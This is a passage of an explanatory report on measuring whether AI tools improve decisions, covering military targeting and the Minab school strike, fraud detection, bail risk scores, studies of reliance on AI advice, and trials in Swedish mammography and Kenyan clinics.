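However, the trial compared the best tool with ordinary staff. Picking the winner of several tools inflates its score, because luck helps decide which tool wins. Suppose seven tools are all truly 85% reliable and judges score 30 plans from each. The best of the seven will score about 93% on average, by chance alone. That effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 points, but a buyer should still expect the same tool to score below 97% next time. The Air Force could fix this by picking the winner on one set of problems and scoring it on another. A fair comparison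 would then match the best tool with the best crew, or a typical tool with a typical crew.

The comparison also depends heavily on who judged the plans and whether they knew which ones came from a machine. For example, judges who had helped build the scenario's rules into the software would tend to rate its plans as viable. It would also help to know why the people in DASH-3 produced viable plans less than half the time. They may have misread the situation, run out of time, or broken a formal rule that an experienced crew would ignore in practice.

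A commander uses only one plan, so the share of viable plans is also an imperfect measure. If each plan's viability is independent of the others, a crew that offers three plans, each with a 48% chance of being viable, has an 86% chance of offering at least one viable plan. A tool that offers ten plans, each with a 97% chance of being viable, has a 26% chance of offering at least one that isn't. The tool is still the better source, but in both cases someone has to tell the good plans from the bad.

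The main limit of these trials is that they tested only planning. The crews and the software started with a target and worked out how to deal with it, so a plan could be viable even if it would destroy the wrong building.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 182 dead. In July, Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter citing reports of at least 175 dead, which, if true, would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. The number of munitions that hit the school was still unknown that month, according to the Associated Press (2026).

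The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes those buildings as a lawful target. The US military's records still listed the school itself as a naval facility. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the list for years after that warning.

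The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office reported deficiencies in 2020. These failures began long before Maven's role in the war.

Other warnings did reach the people who prepared the strikes. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and the sources said this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. If so, the software correctly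 flagged the outdated intelligence and commanders overrode it.

American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

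### What part AI played

The accounts conflict. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, the site ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Press accounts also describe officers as overconfident in Maven's recommendations and report that work on target lists shrank from hours to minutes. If all of this is right, officers trusted the list too much and had too little time to check it.

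Former military leaders gave a different account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a naval compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that was built up over decades and that military lawyers examine. People would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. According to the Washington Post (2026), people familiar with the strike were at first confused about why the site was on the list, and Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role.

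These officials may be right about the list, but AI could have contributed without proposing the school, by letting the military process so many targets that commanders saw no time to recheck the old ones. CNN's account of the rush fits this, but commanders have also rushed at the start of wars without AI, and nobody has shown that these commanders would have heeded the alerts at a slower pace.

If CSIS's figure is right and Maven allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day, the United States could have struck only about 100 targets without it. The compound in Minab might still have been among them, since it had long been listed as a naval site. If the strike had instead been delayed a week, someone might have looked at a recent photograph in that time, or the compound might have been hit anyway.

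The Pentagon's own investigation, the fullest account of the strike, could settle part of this, but the public has not seen it. Investigators submitted a first version to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to release it until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) both carried the story.

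The military had also left out a step that measures outcomes. American damage assessment has three stages. The first two, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence to judge what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources said commanders had not ordered the third stage by early July, which they said was unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

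One source attributed this to events of the year before, when a third-stage assessment found that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had not "obliterated" its capabilities, contradicting President Trump. The White House was furious, and the head of the agency that wrote the assessment later lost the job. If the source is right, officers had a strong reason to prefer the number of targets struck as a measure, because it could not contradict claims about what the strikes had achieved.

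### The case for speed

Supporters of these systems first point to the amount of data. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. The military collects far more, and drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded video that nobody watched. Missing a target is also an error, since a missile launcher that no one sees may fire the next morning.

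They also argue that the old process wasted skilled people. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said analysts spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analyzing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described staff moving information by hand between eight or nine systems that Maven has merged into one. Cooper said AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that American officials also think selecting new targets quickly keeps Iran from rebuilding what it has lost.

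CSET would extend the same approach to other work, such as supplying ammunition to artillery units. It believes AI could shorten the 72 hours that planners now take to prepare a day's air missions, without lowering quality or removing human judgment. It found that the main obstacle was data scattered across individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Minab involved a similar problem, because the target database could not read the system that held the analyst's note. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that connecting these systems, and automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, would reduce such errors. An alert from such a comparison would help only if someone had to resolve it before the strike.

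When software saves staff time on assembling data, they can use that time to process more targets or to think longer about each one. Suppose a target takes 100 minutes, 97 to gather the data and 3 to analyze it, as in Cukor's split, and software cuts the gathering to 10 minutes. In the same 100 minutes, the staff could then process more than seven targets with 3 minutes of analysis each, four with 15 minutes each, or one with 90. The case that Maven improves decisions is strong for the second and third options. The first produces the highest count, but the quality of each decision depends on whether the merged data are better than what staff used to assemble by hand.

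Speed matters most against targets that move. A correct decision about a mobile launcher is useless an hour after the launcher has driven off, so a faster process can be better even if it is slightly less accurate. A school or a naval office will still be there tomorrow, so taking another day to check it usually does little harm. The opening hours of a war are a partial exception, because hitting many fixed sites at once denies the enemy time to scatter what is inside them. A single count that combines launchers and buildings doesn't show how many of the targets required speed.

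### The records that would test it

The military could test the claim that it decides both faster and as well, mostly with records it already keeps or could start keeping:

- how many targets staff rejected at each stage of review, and why
- the time a person spent on each target, and the date of the newest intelligence they looked at
- how many alerts about old intelligence staff overrode, and who approved it
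- the share of struck targets that turned out to be something else
- civilian deaths and injuries, including those that outside groups reported
- the effect on the enemy, such as how many missiles Iran could still launch and how long repairs took

The military should report the rejection rate for proposed targets and the number of civilian deaths per strike separately for moving and fixed targets, and it would need the same figures for targets that staff developed without Maven. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the proposals were excellent or that reviewers were not reading them. Civilian deaths per strike could fall because more of the strikes were on remote radar stations.

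Misidentification is the most important of these and would not take a huge effort to measure. If analysts reviewed 300 randomly chosen strikes and found no misidentified targets, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Even a 1% rate would mean 130 misidentified targets among 13,000, so a force striking that many would want a larger sample. The sample must be random because reviews that start from news reports miss errors the press didn't cover. Commanders would only have to order the third stage of damage assessment for the sample and let analysts publish the result, which might embarrass the commanders.

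## How to measure whether decisions improved

An audit like the one the military could run on its strikes produces a list of right and wrong decisions. To judge an AI system from that list, an evaluator also has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Good decisions and good results

Suppose that in the claims office, each fraudulent claim that staff stop saves £2,000, and each honest claim they stop costs £600 in staff time and harm to the claimant. A reviewer stops a claim with a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and it turns out to be a fraud. The office has saved £2,000, but the decision was poor, because stopping 100 claims like it would catch ten frauds, worth £20,000, and block 90 honest claimants, at a cost of £54,000.

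Another reviewer stops a claim with a 50% chance of being fraudulent, and it turns out to be honest. This time the result was bad but the decision was good, since 100 such stops would gain £100,000 and lose £30,000. If p is the chance of fraud, stopping a claim pays on average when

p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 600

which means whenever p is above about 23%.

Success stories about AI don't by themselves show that decisions improved. Even a system that stopped claims at random would eventually catch a fraud that everyone else would have missed.

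### Finishing the claims office

The office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 200 are fraudulent, and pays every claim it doesn't review. A hit is a fraudulent claim that staff stop, a miss is a fraudulent claim that the office pays, and a false alarm is an honest claim that staff stop.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Hits | 60 | 80 |
| Misses | 140 | 120 |
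| False alarms | 40 | 320 |
| Honest claims paid | 9,760 | 9,480 |
| Share of frauds caught | 30% | 40% |
| Share of stopped claims that were fraudulent | 60% | 20% |
| Monthly value of the stops | £96,000 | −£32,000 |

A manager could truthfully report that the office reviews four times as many claims and catches a third more fraud. But the value of the stops has fallen from (60 × £2,000) − (40 × £600) = £96,000 to (80 × £2,000) − (320 × £600) = −£32,000, so the office would now be better off paying every claim without review.

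Overall accuracy would barely show the problem. The office handled 98.2% of claims correctly before AI and 95.6% afterwards, but paying everything unread would score 98%, because almost all claims are honest. A better summary is the expected loss, the average cost of the errors per claim:

Expected loss = (misses × £2,000 + false alarms × £600) / 10,000

It rises from £30.40 to £43.20 with AI, compared with £40 for an office that stops nothing.

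The result depends on the £600 assigned to each wrongful stop. AI added 20 hits, worth £40,000, and 280 false alarms, so the change pays only if a wrongful stop costs less than £40,000 / 280, or about £143. An office that counts only its own letters and phone calls might put the cost at £100 and conclude that AI gained it £12,000 a month. If it also counts the harm to a claimant who can't pay the rent, £600 may be too low. People will disagree about this cost, so an evaluator should publish the break-even figure next to the result and let readers judge whether the true cost is higher or lower.

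The AI system may still be useful. Only 20 of the additional 300 claims that staff stopped were fraudulent, or 7%. Given the costs, at least 23% would have to be fraudulent to justify stopping them. The office could keep reviewing 4,000 claims but stop only the most suspicious ones. To do that, it needs to know how accurate the system's estimates of the chance of fraud are.

### Scoring stated probabilities

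The Brier score measures how close stated probabilities come to what happened. For each case, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the difference. The score is the average over all cases, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Suppose two systems and a lazy forecaster assess four claims, of which only the first is fraudulent:

| | Claim 1 (fraud) | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Brier score |
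|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious system | 80% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Overconfident system | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Always the average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.19 |

The overconfident system was exactly right about three claims out of four, but its one confident mistake gives it a worse score than a forecaster who never looked at a file. The score also rewards honesty, because people who believe the chance is 70% get their best expected score by stating 70%. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that laboratory studies pay participants according to this score.

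When fraud is rare, even a useless forecast looks good. In the claims office, a forecast of 2% for every claim would score about 0.02, so a system's score means little until the evaluator compares it with that baseline. The score also ignores the costs of errors. A system could improve its score by distinguishing claims with a 1% chance of fraud from those with a 5% chance, but this would not change any decision, because the office should pay both.

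### When the truth is visible only for some cases

The example assumed 200 frauds, but a real office would not know the total. Its records contain only the frauds that staff caught, not those among the thousands of claims it paid unread. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the standard examples. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees only the performance of the people it hires.

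We can't assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with similar records. *Man and machine* explains why this assumption fails for defendants whom judges jail. Judges respond to things that never enter the data, so two defendants with identical records may differ in ways that the judge noticed. Statistical methods can allow for this, but often only by giving a range instead of a single estimate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives such ranges for cases where the decision-maker knew more than the data contain.

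An organization can often do better by collecting the missing data, most directly through a random audit, in which it investigates some cases regardless of what the reviewers or the AI thought of them. If the claims office investigated 500 of its 10,000 claims, it would expect to find about ten frauds. The 95% interval for the fraud rate would run from about 1% to 3.6%, or 100 to 360 frauds a month. That would be enough to show whether fraud is a large problem, but far too imprecise to detect a fall in missed frauds from 140 to 120.

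Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, and officials then decide whether to approve them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* compares officials' decisions on requests that the model rated high-risk with their decisions on a random sample. In 2024/25, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection.

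The random sample makes this much better evidence than a count of flagged requests. But if 2% of ordinary requests were fraudulent, three times that rate would be only 6%, so 94% of the requests the model picked out would be honest. The errors also affect some groups more than others. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the model sent too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review.

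The money saved is harder to establish. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials rejected. That is at most about £710 per rejection, and the cost of building and running the model is not public. DWP thinks its wider controls prevented much more. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), DWP's estimate of fraud in advances went from £20–85 million in 2021/22 to £0–60 million in 2024/25, but DWP has no formal program of random checks to measure it precisely. The two ranges overlap so much that fraud could have almost disappeared or not fallen at all.

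Blind re-judging is cheaper than a full investigation. An experienced reviewer decides a sample of claims again without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original decision, and the office learns how often the two decisions agree. Both could be wrong in the same way, so the reviewer should have more time or information than the original decision-maker. DWP's process already includes some blinding. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by Foxglove, a campaign group that has criticized the department, reports that caseworkers don't see the risk score and receive a random mix of high- and low-risk cases.

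An office can also plant test cases, such as 50 invented frauds among the month's files, and count how many the reviewers stop. The office knows the right answer for each one. But people tend to invent the kinds of fraud they already know about, so the test may overstate how well both the staff and the AI catch real fraud.

If cases are assigned at random, comparing deciders can help estimate some of the missing outcomes. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 random applicants. The strict one approves 600, and 30 default. The lenient one approves 800, and 70 default. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves, the additional 200 borrowers account for 40 defaults, a rate of 20%. This rate estimates how often some of the applicants the strict officer rejected would have defaulted. The outcomes for the 200 applicants whom even the lenient officer rejected remain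 unknown.

*Man and machine* describes a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach to examine how judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more people across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, although the researchers had to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

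### A trial of risk scores for a judge

An evaluator can randomly decide which cases come with AI advice, instead of randomly assigning cases to people. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that this is enough to measure whether the advice reduces errors, even when many outcomes are never observed. They applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must deposit money, known as cash bail, to be released.

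In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. This simple scoring tool uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The researchers count a miss when someone released without a deposit is arrested for a new crime, and a false alarm when someone is given cash bail but would not have been arrested for a new crime without it.

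False alarms, unlike misses, can't be observed directly, because nobody knows what people on cash bail would have done if released without a deposit. But since people were assigned to the two groups at random, both groups contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Each of these people either goes free without a deposit, which can be observed, or becomes a false alarm. If fewer of them go free in one group, that group must have correspondingly more false alarms.

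Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score, the judge lets 750 people go free, of whom 180 are rearrested and 570 are not. In 1,000 cases with the score, 730 go free, of whom 170 are rearrested and 560 are not. The score has led to 10 fewer misses and, by the argument above, 10 more false alarms. The researchers then combine the two:

Loss = share of misses + ℓ × share of false alarms

Here ℓ is the weight given to a false alarm relative to a miss. In the example, the score leaves the loss unchanged if ℓ is 1, reduces it if false alarms matter less than misses, and increases it if they matter more. The method gives the difference in false alarms between the two groups, which is what an evaluator needs, but not the total in either group.

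In the real data, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the score and 69.9% without it (the second figure is from counts in an earlier version by Ben-Michael and colleagues). The judge set cash bail about equally often, in 25.6% of cases with the score and 25.2% without it, and the score made no significant difference to misses, false alarms or total errors. A vendor could still have reported the increase in agreement as a sign of successful adoption.

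The trial had no group of cases that the score decided alone, so it can only give a range for how well the score would have done without the judge. The uncertainty comes from the 7–9% of cases in which the score recommended release and the judge set bail. The range was still narrow enough to show that the score alone would have produced more false alarms. If a false alarm is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss, the judge did better than the score would have. At lower ratios, the data did not clearly favor either. Llama 3, a now-outdated open language model, was also harsher than the judge.

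Ben-Michael and colleagues call the results an illustration because they cover 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The same judge decided cases with and without the score, so if seeing it changed how the judge thought about other defendants, the trial would understate the score's effect. The definition of an error is also narrow, since someone who would be rearrested with or without cash bail counts as correctly bailed even though bail would not prevent the rearrest.

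### Person alone, AI alone, and both together

A full evaluation compares the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI. Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and reviewers who use the AI are right 80% of the time. Using the AI raises the reviewers' accuracy by ten points, but they are still five points less accurate than the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments covering 370 effects, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small gap. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate gap, and that they did better in 85% of the studies.

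The right comparison depends on the organization's alternatives. If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant figure is the uplift over the person alone, which was usually positive. If the organization could let the AI handle routine cases by itself, it also needs to compare the combination with the AI alone. The review covers systems much weaker than today's. MIT Sloan notes that combinations did best where people alone outperformed the AI, which is now less often the case.

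An organization can collect much of this data during ordinary work by having reviewers record a decision before they see the AI's. Each case then has a human answer, an AI answer and a final answer. Reviewers may put less thought into an answer they expect to revise, so a separate group working without AI still gives a better measure of how people decide alone.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

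The three answers also show how people use the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't distinguish good use from over-reliance, because it includes accepting both right and wrong advice.

Some recent experiments found severe over-reliance on AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. People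 with access were also more confident, although about half the advice was bad.

If people's behavior stayed the same, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised their average score, because 0.36 × 71.0 + 0.64 × 31.5 is about 45.8. People can therefore rely on a chatbot far too much and still gain overall. Over-reliance becomes dangerous when the AI is wrong more often than people expect, or when its rare errors do serious harm.

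In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, asking about small visual details in films that the AI would nearly always get wrong. In the first, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In another, AI access cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 points to 76. When participants won or lost ten cents per answer, they consulted the AI slightly less and got more right, but still did worse than people without it.

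These were trick questions, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about everyday use. The finding still matters for the claims office, where the equivalent of "I don't know" is asking the claimant for another document. A system that always supplies a recommendation may lead reviewers to skip that step, which would make reviews faster.

People can also rely on AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, which included skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. People who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. The AI was right in most of these disagreements, so people rejected right advice in about 14% of all cases and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in about 3%.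 In these datasets, checking only for over-reliance would have missed most of these errors.

Reliance on AI can also be close to ideal. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quiz teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when two AI models agreed on a wrong answer, they misled the teams more than 10% of the time.

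These studies probably differ in large part because they asked different questions. People who have no idea of the answer have little reason to resist a fluent chatbot, while a dermatologist who has already formed an opinion has some reason to keep it. But even very experienced professionals can be misled. In one experiment with mammograms, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the courts, *Man and machine* finds frequent overrides and little sign of over-reliance. It also describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently by using relevant facts that it lacked, so rejecting advice is not always a mistake.

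Showing people more of an AI's workings may not help them tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed both the photos and the specifications. Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, even though the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

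Feedback looks more promising. When Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been correct, participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time instead of 20%, and followed right advice slightly more often. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) also cites evidence that learning the correct answer after each case helps people judge how accurate they and the AI are. Reviewers in the claims office rarely get this feedback, because nobody tells them which of the claims they paid were fraudulent. A random audit could provide it, which would help train reviewers as well as measure their accuracy.

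Berger and colleagues propose changing the procedure instead. A person and the AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person settles it without seeing the AI's answer. When the researchers simulated this with the existing decisions, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. It was less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake, but the AI was right 77% of the time. Because this was a simulation, the gain in a real office could be smaller. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, which would lower the number of claims the office reviews per hour.

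## Trials that measured accuracy and consequences

Few trials of AI follow a decision far enough to measure its effects on people. The US Air Force's planning experiments, for example, did not go beyond the plans themselves. Medical trials have gone further, partly because hospitals and clinics already record who falls ill and who comes back. But these trials take a long time, and some of the best have ended without a clear answer about the effects on patients.

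### Mammograms in Sweden

Sweden invites women to breast screening every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group.

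*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports the early headline result, a 44% drop in reading workload with AI. This throughput figure follows almost directly from how the AI sorted the scans. If every scan normally gets two readings, a 44% cut means that about 88% of scans went to a single radiologist. Picking 88% of the scans at random would have saved just as much work, so the figure doesn't show whether the AI picked the right ones.

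The researchers therefore published the saving together with a safety check on the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The check was meant to test whether detection had dropped, and the results were enough to support the claim that it had not.

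The next analysis put cancer detection at 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of 29%. Higher detection is not always better, because some cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The expert panel thinks most of the gain is real because the additional cancers were mostly small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, although small tumors that have not spread include the ones most likely to be harmless.

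*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
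| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is calculated from the first two rows, and with AI it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It can therefore rise just because radiologists find more cancers, including harmless ones. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 with AI, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain doesn't depend on a fall in interval cancers.

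The rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, is the best evidence in the trial because finding harmless tumors can't lower it. The main danger of the new procedure is that a single radiologist will miss tumors a second would have seen. Those tumors are likely to surface before the next screening, which would raise the rate.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did. The results therefore support the claim that screening with AI needs far fewer readings and is not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but they don't establish that AI prevents 12% of those cancers. If 12% is the true difference, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

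Other results favor the AI. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, the kind doctors most often suspect of being harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large ones (38 versus 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

A health service short of radiologists has good reason to act on this trial. We still don't know whether fewer women die, and finding out would take a larger and longer trial. The final result also came three years after the last woman joined, so a hospital buying such a system now will probably get different software.

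### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with about four years of training see most patients without a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officers' notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if nothing seems wrong, a yellow mark for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious concern. Officers must acknowledge red alerts.

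*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the AI tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

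The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed on whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between pairs of them was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement mostly blurs a difference between groups, so it gives little reason to think the gain is overstated. But the raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without, so some apparent improvements in care may be improvements in note-writing.

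When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models do the same rating, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19% and 22%. They suggest Goodhart's law as one explanation, because clinicians with the tool had been writing notes that a similar model would accept.

A decision based only on throughput would have led Penda to drop the tool. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without, which at a constant pace means 21% fewer patients an hour. The extra time seems to have gone into dealing with the alerts.

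Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The outcome measure was also less reliable than it sounds. Patients whose prescriptions the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), presumably because they had received the medicine they wanted. OpenAI paid for the study, and seven of the 18 researchers worked there.

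Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in *Nature Medicine* in the summer of 2026. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days, losing touch with about 1%. They counted a treatment failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

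| Measure | Result with AI, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Notes with an appropriate diagnosis | Odds 74% higher |
| Notes with an appropriate treatment plan | Odds 71% higher |
| Correct use of antibiotics, in patients with fever | No significant difference |
| Treatment failures | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; odds 23% lower after adjustment, not significant |

In the last row, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups saw their patients in different places. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported this as a 23% decrease that was not significant.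 The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is fragile because the result changes direction with the adjustment.

The trial was too small to detect a modest reduction in failures. The researchers had planned to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%. If treatment errors caused every failure and AI cut those errors by 13%, as in the earlier study, failures would drop only from 2.0% to about 1.74%. Detecting that would take about 130,000 patients, allowing for the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar outcomes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000.

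Most treatment errors can't have kept patients from feeling better. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients whom Penda reached said they felt better a week later. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover whatever the clinician decides, but better decisions can still matter a great deal to the few who wouldn't recover on their own.

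NPR describes one such case. A clinical officer thought a baby had a cold, but an alert about a fast heart rate led her to listen to the baby's chest, and she found signs of a heart defect. Counting treatment failures within 14 days might not capture a benefit like this.

The trial may also understate the value of the tool's advice, because it measured the tool as clinicians used it. Expert reviewers rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% of them fully and ignored 23%. Coaching helped in Penda's earlier study, where the share of AI-group visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40% to about 20% after the coaching began.

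Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The model costs four cents a patient, so if the estimate is right, Penda pays about $8 in model fees for each failure it prevents. Setting up and maintaining the system costs more. Nobody has proved that the tool helps patients, but it looks like a reasonable bet, and a manager doesn't have to wait for a trial of 139,000 people before using it.

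### Why an intermediate measure can mislead

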